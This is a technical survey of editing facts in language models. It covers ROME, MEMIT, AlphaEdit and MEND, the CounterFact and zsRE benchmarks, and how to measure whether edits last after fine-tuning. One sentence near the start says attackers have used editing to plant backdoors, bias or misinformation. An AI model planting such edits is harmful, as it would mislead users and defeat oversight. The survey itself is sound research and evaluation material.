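# Robustness of edited neural networks: whether edits last and what they do to the rest of the model

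## What a model edit is and how it is made

A model edit is a targeted change to a trained neural network, meant to change its answers to particular inputs without affecting the rest of its behaviour. Most edits so far have been to large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most replace a single fact. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a model trained in 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson when asked who the UK prime minister is. A good edit makes it answer Boris Johnson, both to that question and to a shorter version of it, without changing its answer about Lionel Messi's team. Mitchell (2022), in *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, illustrates the same kind of edit in image generators and image classifiers.

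The obvious alternative to editing is to retrain the model, but this is very expensive for a large model, and facts continually go out of date. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the further example of a company that wants a model to contain facts about its own products. Fine-tuning is less expensive than retraining. It continues the training for a short while, here on the one corrected example. It is simple and works on any model, but Mitchell and colleagues report that it tends to overfit: the model may give the new answer to the exact question but not to rewordings of it, or start giving that answer to questions it doesn't fit.

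Attackers have also used editing to plant backdoors, bias or misinformation, according to work cited in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026). Whether it is good that an edit lasts therefore depends on who made it.

### A fact, and what counts as changing it

Researchers who study editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). The subject and relation form a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and the object is what the model should produce next. An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, for instance to Paris. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) note in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that edits work in one direction. Changing how the model completes a sentence about what the Space Needle is does not change how it completes one that starts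 from Seattle and asks for its landmark, so changing both takes two edits.

In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. If an edit changes who is prime minister, its scope includes rewordings of that question and consequences of the change, such as which country Boris Johnson governs. Questions about the deputy prime minister are outside the scope, although they look very similar. Mitchell says in his lecture that the failures researchers actually see are among the hard cases just inside or just outside the scope.

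### The layer that holds the fact

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, keeps one vector for each token, called the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state. A two-layer network, called the MLP or feed-forward layer, then processes each token separately and adds its output to the hidden state. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W$. This second matrix maps an input vector $k$ to an output vector $v = Wk$. The letters stand for key and value, because the matrix can be viewed as a store that returns the value associated with a given key.

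*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer acts as a separate memory, responding to some pattern in the text and contributing its own value vector. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole weight matrix as one linear memory, which makes it possible to compute an edit by ordinary least squares.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced a procedure called causal tracing to find which layer to edit. The procedure runs a prompt through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and saves all the hidden states. It then runs the prompt again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model answer wrongly. Further runs keep the noise but restore one saved state at a time, to measure how much of the correct answer's probability each state recovers. Over 1,000 factual statements,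 the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points, while attention's was only 1.6. Some prompts differed from the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the token that mattered was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

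Locate-then-edit methods first pick layers thought to hold a fact and then compute a change to those layers' weights.

### The ROME update

The first of them was ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It changes one matrix in one layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). Suppose $W$ already stores many pairs, and set the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. ROME assumes that training has left $W$ at the least-squares optimum, where $\|WK - V\|^2$ is as small as possible. Such a $W$ satisfies the normal equation

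$$WKK^T = VK^T.$$

The edited matrix $W'$ should fit the old pairs as closely as it can while sending the new key $k$ to the new value $v$ exactly. This is least squares with an equality constraint, and the standard tool is a Lagrangian with a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(W'k - v).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives $W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^T$. Subtract the normal equation, write $C$ for $KK^T$, and nearly everything cancels:

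$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^T.$$

The last step uses the symmetry of $C$ and assumes that $C$ has an inverse. Putting this $W'$ into the constraint $W'k = v$ then fixes the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}.$$

The change is the product of one column and one row, hence "rank-one". What it does to any other key $q$ follows by multiplying out:

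$$W'q = Wq + \frac{k^T C^{-1} q}{k^T C^{-1} k}\,(v - Wk).$$

The edit shifts the output for every key along the same direction, from the fact's old value to its new one. The fraction gives the size of the shift, which depends on how much $q$ overlaps with $k$ after $C^{-1}$ reweights the space. The true list of old keys is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 key vectors that the model produces on Wikipedia text. They only need to estimate $C$ up to a constant factor, because its overall scale cancels in the fraction.

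They still have to choose $k$ and $v$. For the key, they run the subject through the model after several short random prefixes and average the vectors at the subject's last token. They average because a subject appears in many contexts. Without the prefixes, the overall score on their benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1. For the value, they keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model produce the new object when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after an edit places it in Paris.

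That second term matters because these models process text from left to right, so the state at the subject's last token depends only on the text up to that point. When the relation comes after the subject, the key encodes the subject but nothing about the question. Other questions about the Space Needle, such as its height or architect, can therefore retrieve the same edited value, and their answers stay the same only if $v$ still contains the information they need.

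### An edit in two dimensions

Small numbers make the mechanism visible. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that before the edit every key comes out unchanged. The fact to edit has key $k = (1,0)$, and its new value is $v = (0,2)$. Then $v - Wk = (-1,2)$, the denominator is 1, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

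The edited matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ is at right angles to $k$, so its output doesn't change. But $(0.8, 0.6)$, which the original matrix left unchanged, now goes to $(0, 2.2)$, because its dot product with $k$ is 0.8 and its output therefore shifts by 0.8 times as much as the output for $k$.

Whether that is a fault depends on what $(0.8, 0.6)$ represents. If it is the key for the same subject in a different context, the edit has generalised, but if it belongs to another tower in Seattle, the edit has leaked. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the formula which has happened.

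The matrix $C$ gives some control. Setting $C$ to the identity plus nine times the outer product of $(0.8, 0.6)$ with itself mimics a sample with many old keys near that vector. The same formula then gives the last column below.

| Key | Before the edit | After, with $C$ the identity | After, with $C$ weighted towards (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
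| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) | (0.61, 0.98) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.02, −1.04) |

The crowded key now takes about 19% of the change instead of 80%, but $(0,1)$, which was safe before, now moves a long way. The covariance term therefore shifts interference towards directions in which the sample had few keys, rather than removing it. It does this whether the protected key was a neighbour or a rewording that should have moved. Two dimensions exaggerate the effect, since a real layer has thousands and so has much more room to place a change away from other keys.

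### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands in a batch. Let $K_1$ hold the new keys and $V_1$ their target values, and let $R = V_1 - WK_1$ be the gap between the targets and what the layer currently gives. MEMIT adds

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is the covariance of old keys multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old pairs count against the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) pins down the difference from ROME: ROME enforces the new fact as an equality, whereas MEMIT puts it into the least-squares sum with everything else. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ the identity, MEMIT would take the edited key only halfway, to $(0.5, 1)$. A larger $C_0$ would hold it back further. What the compromise buys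 is a closed formula for any number of facts.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, on the reasoning that smaller changes to each matrix do less harm. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new object. It then changes layer 3, aiming to close one sixth of the gap between the current hidden state at layer 8 and this target. Next it measures the gap again and changes layer 4, aiming to close one fifth of what remains. It continues in this way up to layer 8, where it aims to close the rest. It has to measure the gap each time because a change in one layer alters the inputs to all the layers above it.

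AlphaEdit keeps this structure and changes how it protects old facts. MEMIT trades new errors against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, would rather confine the change to directions that the old keys do not use. If $K_0$ holds the keys to preserve, its null space (strictly, the left null space) contains every direction at right angles to all of them, and a matrix $P$ that projects onto this space satisfies $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ for any $\Delta$. Adding $\Delta P$ to the weights then leaves $WK_0$ as it was. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits and $I$ for the identity matrix, the update is

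$$\Delta P = R K_1^T P\,(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I)^{-1}.$$

In the toy example, preserving $(0,1)$ leaves the first axis free, so an edit to $(1,0)$ doesn't affect $(0,1)$. If $(0.8, 0.6)$ must also be preserved, the two preserved keys span the plane and leave no direction free for an edit. Real layers come close to this, because the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^T$ are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues, who estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, therefore count a direction as free when its eigenvalue is below 0.01. Their proof that preserved facts don't change assumes an exact null space, but the working method uses an approximate one and protects only facts that resemble the sample.

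Despite these differences, the locate-then-edit methods are closely related. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write most of them as variants of a single objective, which is to map the key at the decisive token to its new value while still mapping a sample of other keys to their existing values.

### Learned editors, and edits that leave the weights alone

MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trains a separate set of much smaller networks to produce the weight change instead of solving for it. These networks adjust the gradient that fine-tuning on the new answer would use. For a layer with a $d \times d$ matrix, this gradient has $d^2$ entries, far too many to feed into another network when $d$ is around 10,000. But for a single token, the gradient is the product of two vectors of length $d$, the layer's input $u$ and the error signal $\delta$ that comes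 back from the output. MEND's networks take these vectors and return adjusted versions, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, and the edit subtracts a multiple of $\tilde\delta\tilde u^T$ from the weights.

The editor networks learn from a set of example edits. One part of their training loss rewards the right answer to a reworded question, and the other penalises any change in the answers to unrelated questions. Training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models above 10 billion parameters. An edit then takes about a tenth of a second, Meng and colleagues estimate, while ROME takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL. But each new base model requires a new editor, and the quality of the examples limits how well an editor works.

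Fine-tuning remains the standard baseline. It is usually applied to one layer, sometimes with a cap on how far each weight may move. Two other approaches leave the base model unchanged. SERAC, the memory-based editor of Mitchell and colleagues, stores edits in a list, and a classifier estimates whether a new input falls within the scope of any of them. If it does, a small separate model answers using that edit; otherwise the original model answers. In-context knowledge editing (IKE) puts the new fact into the prompt. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) precede the fact with three kinds of worked examples, which demonstrate copying a new fact, applying it to a reworded question, and ignoring it when the question is about something else. Such prompts are long, and *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) attempts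 to replace them with much shorter ones. In both approaches, the edit lasts only while the list or prompt remains attached to the model.

### CounterFact and zsRE

Two datasets recur throughout this literature. One is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), which comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. In that paper, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) turned relations into natural-language questions to train systems that extract facts from text. In the editing benchmark, each record has a question with its answer, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question. For example, one record asks whom the Sun Public License is named after, and its unrelated question asks which continent Mount Whillans is on. Meng and colleagues observe that the test hardly detects leakage, where an edit changes other facts, because the unrelated questions are so remote from the edited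 fact.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true fact with a false one, so the model cannot have learned the answer beforehand. One record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Besides rewordings, a record has neighbourhood prompts, which are about other subjects that share the original object. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, these prompts may be about the Louvre, which is also in Paris. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because their keys lie close to the edited one, where a linear edit will leak, going by the two-dimensional example.

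Their results for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact show the trade-off. Edit success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the editing prompt, and paraphrase success is the same share for reworded prompts. Neighbourhood success, a measure of locality, is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which the old answer is still more probable than the new one.

| Method | Edit success (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | Neighbourhood success (%) |
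|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with capped weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method in the table succeeds on the prompt it was fitted to, so edit success alone is a weak test. Capping the weight changes in fine-tuning prevents most of the leakage, but the edit then fails on nearly half of the rewordings. ROME does well on both measures, but the table's results are for single edits. When Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J, applying ROME to one fact after another gave an edit success of 21.0% and reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated questions from 27.0% to 0.9%. MEMIT reached an edit success of 96.7% and kept accuracy on unrelated questions at 26.6%.

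### What happens to a model after the edit

Developers routinely adapt models to new tasks, so an edited model is seldom the final version. Three methods of adaptation matter for whether edits last. Full fine-tuning continues training on new data and may change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices $B$ and $A$ for each adapted layer, whose product it adds to the frozen matrix. DoRA, a variant from 2024, separates the length of the weight vectors from their direction (Zelenin and Zhuravlyova, *Scaling DoRA*, 2026). It learns the lengths directly and, according to *ChainDoRA* (2026), uses LoRA to adapt the direction.

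All three can unintentionally disturb an edit. Suppose fine-tuning adds a matrix $D$ to the edited layer. The layer then maps the edited key $k$ to $v + Dk$ instead of $v$, and whether the new answer persists depends on the size and direction of $Dk$. If fine-tuning also changes the layers below, the same prompt produces a slightly different $k$.

The usual criteria for an edit describe the model just after the edit is made. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them as reliability on the exact query, generality over rewordings and consequences, and specificity on everything unrelated. Someone who relies on the model later also needs to know whether it still gives the new answer when the wording changes, when further edits arrive, or after fine-tuning or compression. They also need to know whether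 the model's other answers and abilities are intact, and whether it copes with unfamiliar inputs and further changes as well as it did before the edit. An edit can produce the new answer reliably and still damage the rest of the model. After plain fine-tuning, GPT-J gave the new answer for every CounterFact edit in the test of Meng and colleagues, but its neighbourhood success fell from 83.0% to 10.3%.

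## Deciding what to measure and what to compare it with

Plain fine-tuning succeeded on every CounterFact edit in GPT-J, but an edit counted as a success if the model assigned the new object a higher probability than the old one, regardless of what the model would have written. Researchers make choices like this differently, and the choices can change a result by tens of points, so anyone testing an edit has to make them first.

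### Edit success, paraphrase success and locality

Meng and colleagues give the formulas in their paper on MEMIT. Let $x_i$ be the prompt used for edit $i$, $o_i$ the old object and $o_i^*$ the new one. CounterFact counts the edit as a success, $s_i = 1$, when

$$P(o_i^*\mid x_i) > P(o_i\mid x_i),$$

and as a failure, $s_i = 0$, otherwise. The zsRE rule is stricter, because the new object must be the model's most probable output. On both datasets, edit success is the average of $s_i$ over all the edits, and paraphrase success applies the same test to rewordings. Neighbourhood success reverses the inequality, while the locality score on zsRE is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly.

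One CounterFact record changes Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender, using the editing prompt "Percy Snow, the". Suppose that after the edit the model gives "goaltender" a probability of 2%, "linebacker" 1% and "former" 30%. The edit succeeds under CounterFact's rule because "goaltender" is more likely than "linebacker", but it fails under the zsRE rule because "goaltender" is not the most likely next word. A user who typed the prompt would probably never see the word "goaltender".

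A model can pass the CounterFact rule even when it no longer writes usable text. After Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits, edit success was 99.4%. But their measure of variety in the generated text fell from 622 to 294, which they describe as complete generation failure.

A model can score above zero before any edit. GPT-J starts with an edit success of 15.2% on CounterFact, because it sometimes rates the false object as more probable than the true one. It starts at 26.4% on zsRE, because the "new" facts there are true and the model learned some of them in training.

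### Supplying the answer while testing for it

Many answers are several tokens long, so "most probable output" needs a further rule. The usual one is teacher forcing, in which the tester appends the correct answer to the question and checks, at each position in the answer, whether the model's top prediction is the correct next token. The score is the share of tokens that match. Even if the model gets one token wrong, it receives the correct token as input for the next prediction. In free generation, also called autoregressive decoding, the model continues from its own output, so one wrong token can change everything after it, as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) points out.

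Teacher forcing also gives credit for ordinary fluency. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, use the example of a question about where someone works. Once the model is given "Massachusetts", it will probably predict "Institute of Technology" whoever the question is about. To see how much this matters, they put 2,000 of the unrelated zsRE questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another language model judge its answers. The judge marked 67% of the answers as disagreeing with the dataset. The teacher-forced score on those questions was still 37.6%, against 40.6% on the questions the model got right, so the score barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Requiring the exact wording has the opposite problem of rejecting correct answers, since only 0.5% of the answers that the judge accepted matched the dataset's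 string.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how such choices affect published results. They built a dataset, QAEdit, of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and edited models to correct their wrong answers. They tested six methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. Average edit success on QAEdit was 95.6% under the conventional scoring and 38.9% under scoring closer to ordinary use. The same change of scoring lowered success from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new dataset was not the main cause of the drop.

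The two protocols differ in four ways. The conventional one repeats the editing prompt exactly, uses teacher forcing, cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, and scores the share of matching tokens. The realistic one puts task instructions before the question, lets the model generate freely, ends the output at a natural stopping point, and uses another language model to judge whether the answer is right. Yang and colleagues varied these choices on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. The rows below arrange their results so that each row keeps the changes above it and adds one more. The editing methods GRACE and WISE store edits in extra memory attached to the model.

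| Scoring | Fine-tuning (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | WISE (%) | GRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| With task instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| With free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| With a judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| With natural stopping | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

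For every method except GRACE, the largest drop comes from letting the model decide when to stop, although teacher forcing has attracted most of the criticism. The effect of teacher forcing depends on the prompt. When the test repeated the editing prompt exactly, switching to free generation lowered the scores of four of the five methods by less than 4 points and WISE's by 14. When instructions preceded the prompt, the drops ranged from 8 to 38 points.

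Natural stopping lowers scores so much because edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. One model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics by repeating Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over. This answer contains the new fact, but the model has lost its ability to finish a sentence. Another model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, began with the target answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". This answer contradicts itself, so it is fair to count it as a failed edit. A tester who wants to know whether the edit holds and whether the model still works should record these two failures separately.

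Conventional scoring remains common. *KLOD* (2026) calls teacher forcing the standard protocol and uses it for its main results. It also checks 500 cases by free generation and reaches the same main conclusions. *HoReN* (2026) uses free generation but fixes the output at the length of the correct answer and scores the share of matching tokens, which leaves out the step that lowered scores most in the table. Rankings can stay the same under a lenient protocol, as they largely did in *KLOD*, but in the table GRACE goes from second place to last.

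Using another language model as the judge has its own weaknesses. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that most target answers are under five tokens long, while the usual templates let the model generate up to 512. The judge also has only the text to go on, so it can't tell whether the old fact is still stored inside the model. The best default for testing whether an edit works in use is still to let the model generate freely until it stops naturally, using the prompt format users will have. It is also worth recording the probabilities of the old and new answers, since they can show an edit weakening before the output changes.

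### Locality as change from the unedited model

The usual locality scores compare the edited model with the dataset's answers, although an edit can be perfectly local in a model that had those answers wrong all along. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with its own earlier self. One of their measures takes the $k$ most probable next tokens after a question, before and after the edit, and reports the share that appear in both sets:

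$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k^{\text{before}} \cap S_k^{\text{after}}|}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$, this is the share of questions for which the model's top prediction hasn't changed.

Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, varying the weight MEMIT places on old keys from 150 to 1,500,000. Neighbourhood success stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, compared with 89.3% for the unedited model, while the share of unchanged top predictions ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. At MEMIT's usual setting, neighbourhood success was 1.6 points lower than in the unedited model, but the top prediction had changed for 23% of the prompts.

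On zsRE, AlphaEdit's edits left the top prediction unchanged on only 32.6% of unrelated questions, against 46.0% for MEMIT's. Yet the conventional teacher-forced score on those questions rose from about 38.5% before editing to 43.3% after MEMIT's edits and 45.3% after AlphaEdit's, which wrongly makes AlphaEdit look like the more careful method.

Overlap has limits too. It covers only the first token of the answer, and it counts a harmless switch from "the" to "a" as a change. Part of the evidence for it is also close to circular, since we would expect a measure of change to track a setting meant to limit change. Overlap is still the better guide to whether an edit has disturbed the model, as long as someone also reads a sample of the changed answers.

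General benchmarks are too coarse to replace tests written specifically for locality. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) measured locality with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and even the worst editing method scored within 1.17 points of the unedited model. Questions written to test locality showed clearer differences between the methods.

A locality score means little without the edit success score. In the MEMIT paper, MEND kept 83.0% neighbourhood success after 10,000 CounterFact edits, almost the same as the unedited model's 83.5%. But its edit success was 15.7%, only half a percentage point above the unedited model's.

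### Reversion and retention

When an edit stops working, the model may give the old answer again, which is called reversion, or it may give a third answer. Cheng and colleagues describe an edit that changed an engraver's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. CounterFact's rule can't detect a third answer because it compares only the probabilities of the old and new ones, so measuring reversion requires generated text.

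*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) searches each generated answer for both the new object and the old one. Simple searching can mislead when answers are longer, since "in Paris, not Seattle" contains both. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) therefore keeps only the first sentence and, when counting reversions, discards any text after phrases such as "instead of" or "not". This handles the Paris example but would miss a reversion phrased as "not Paris but Seattle", so checking a sample by hand is worthwhile.

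The retention rate is the share of facts that the model still answers as intended after a later change. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, let the model generate until it produces a token that isn't a stop word (a common word such as "the"). If that token matches the target, they count the fact as retained. For a set $F$ of facts,

$$\text{retention rate} = \frac{\text{facts in } F \text{ whose first non-stop token is the target}}{|F|}.$$

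The same formula works for edited facts and for intrinsic knowledge (the facts the model learned in its original training), so the two can be compared. It doesn't penalise a model for starting its answer with "the", but a one-token test can't distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi" if both begin with the token "New".

### Why net change hides losses

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 edits, and 900 of them work. After fine-tuning, 100 of those 900 fail, while 40 edits that had failed start to work.

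| | Works after fine-tuning | Fails after fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked before | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Failed before | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Edit success falls from 90% to 84%, a loss of 6 points. But anyone relying on one of the 900 working edits faced a higher risk than that, because 100 of them stopped working. Cheng and colleagues introduced the edit flip ratio to capture this:

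$$\text{edit flip ratio} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before and fail after}}{\text{edits that worked before}} = \frac{100}{900} = 11.1\%.$$

Their printed formula is ambiguous. It divides by the number of outcomes $s_i$ with no condition on which edits to include, so a reader could divide by all 1,000 edits and get 10%. The accompanying text specifies that the denominator is the number of edits that succeeded before fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues also report the relative fall in edit success, which here would be 6/90, or 6.7%. The same table can therefore give 6, 6.7, 10 or 11.1, depending on the formula.

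Retention rates need the same care. Of the 900 edits that worked before fine-tuning, 800 still work afterwards, so the retention rate is 88.9%. Counting every edit that works after fine-tuning gives 84% instead. Wen and Zhang avoid this problem by training each edit until it succeeds. When every edit works at the start, the retention rate and the flip ratio add up to 100%, as long as both use the same scoring.

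Simple bookkeeping links the flip ratio to the fall in edit success. Let $p$ be the share of edits that worked before fine-tuning, $f$ the flip ratio, and $e$ the share of all edits that failed before and work afterwards. Then

$$\text{fall in edit success} = pf - e.$$

Since $e$ can't be negative or exceed $1-p$, the fall is between $pf - (1-p)$ and $pf$. In the example, it is between 0 and 10 points.

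Some figures in Cheng and colleagues' paper fall outside these limits. For 10,000 CounterFact edits made in GPT-J with MEMIT, edit success fell from 99.10% to 94.46% after fine-tuning with DoRA, and the flip ratio was 20.95%. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to failed edits that start working. But only 0.9% of the edits had failed, so even if all of them started working, a flip ratio of 20.95% would imply a fall of at least 19.9 points, not 4.64. On zsRE, with 100 MEMIT edits and LoRA, edit success fell by 10.28 points although the flip ratio was only 5%. Edit success before fine-tuning was 99.07%, which is impossible if each of the 100 edits counts only as a success or a failure. Most likely, the two measures score answers differently, with edit success giving partial credit on zsRE. Until this is confirmed, it is safer to treat them as separate results than to subtract one from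 the other.

### Two penalties for unfamiliar inputs

Fine-tuning changes the model, but the inputs may also change. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, edited image models, for example to recognise vehicles on snow, and tested them on corrupted or unfamiliar pictures. They define two out-of-distribution (OOD) penalties. Write $\text{Acc}(f, D)$ for the accuracy of model $f$ on a set of images $D$, and $\tilde D$ for a corrupted version of that set. Then

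$$\text{original-task OOD penalty} = \text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}}, \tilde D_{\text{orig}}) - \text{Acc}(f_{\text{orig}}, \tilde D_{\text{orig}}),$$

$$\text{editing-task OOD penalty} = \text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}}, \tilde D_{\text{edit}}) - \text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}}, D_{\text{edit}}).$$

The original-task penalty compares the accuracy of two models on the same corrupted images, such as blurred photographs of everything the classifier was trained to recognise. The editing-task penalty compares one model's accuracy on two sets of images, such as clear and blurred vehicles on snow. Both penalties are negative when accuracy falls, so a "larger penalty" means a more negative number.

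If the unedited classifier gets 50% of the blurred photographs right and the edited one 46%, the original-task penalty is −4 points. The edited model may have lost the same 4 points on clear photographs, so the tester also needs both models' accuracies on those to tell whether the edit made the model more sensitive to blur. Suppose the edited model gets 80% of the clear photographs of vehicles on snow right and 60% of the blurred ones, for an editing-task penalty of −20 points. If the unedited model's accuracy on the same images also fell by 20 points, from 60% to 40%, the edit would be no more fragile than the rest of the model.

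### Controls

The unedited model is the baseline for every measure in this section. Without that comparison, a tester may credit an edit with answers the model already gave, or blame the edit for errors the model already made. Yang and colleagues guard against the first mistake by testing only on questions that the model answered wrongly before the edit.

A test that involves fine-tuning also needs a model that was fine-tuned in the same way but never edited. Cheng and colleagues build all four combinations: the base model, a fine-tuned model, an edited model, and a model edited and then fine-tuned. In a hypothetical example, these models answer the following shares of unedited facts correctly.

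| | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never edited | 80 | 74 |
| Edited | 77 | 65 |

The edited model loses 12 points after fine-tuning, but the unedited one also loses 6. Only the other 6 points are evidence that editing made the model more fragile. A tester who saw only the bottom row would attribute the whole loss to fragility. Wen and Zhang made this comparison and found little difference between the edited and unedited models.

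To show that edited facts are less durable than others, a test has to compare them with unedited facts to which the model initially assigns equal probability. Otherwise it may only show that facts with a lower initial probability are easier to lose. For example, if the model gives an edited answer a probability of 55% and an unedited one 95%, a small disturbance could change the edited answer but not the other, even if both are stored in the same way.

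Wen and Zhang chose 50 facts to edit and 100 to leave alone, all of which the original model answered correctly by a wide margin. This matches the two groups before editing, but it doesn't guarantee that the edited model is as confident in the new answers as in the comparison facts, which is the match that matters. The comparison facts also need measuring again after the edit and before the fine-tuning. In their experiments, editing alone reduced retention of these facts from 100% to about 80%, and someone who measured only at the start and end would have blamed fine-tuning for that loss.

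The fine-tuning data should contain nothing about the edited facts. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris and the fine-tuning data places it in Seattle, the model may relearn the old fact, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the edit was too weak to survive unrelated training. Data that repeats the new answer causes the opposite error by making the edit look durable. Wen and Zhang filter their training data for this reason, and when they fine-tune on other CounterFact records, they also make sure that none overlap with the edits.

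A fair comparison of editing methods gives each edited model the same amount of fine-tuning. Otherwise, the method whose model trained longest may look the most fragile. Wen and Zhang keep the training settings the same and stop at a fixed target for each task, such as 95% accuracy in classifying film reviews. Testing too few edited facts also makes comparisons unreliable. With 50 facts, a retention rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a 5-point gap between two methods could easily be chance.

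## Testing the edit with new wording, context, challenge and negation

ROME and MEMIT fit each edit to one short prompt, with a few random words in front of it. Users rarely type that prompt. They raise the subject halfway through a conversation, call it "he" or "it", or tell the model it made a mistake. The rewordings in CounterFact and zsRE mostly change a few words, so high paraphrase success is weak evidence that an edit will hold in ordinary use.

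### Longer prompts and indirect questions

Ma, Ju and colleagues tested more realistic prompts in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. They edited Llama-2-7B-chat one fact at a time, using 2,000 CounterFact records, and asked about each fact in several forms. The direct prompt is the one used for the edit. A cloze prompt puts the fact in a longer sentence with a gap for the answer, such as one about the excitement around a television show's debut that omits the channel's name. A third form replaces the subject's name with a pronoun.

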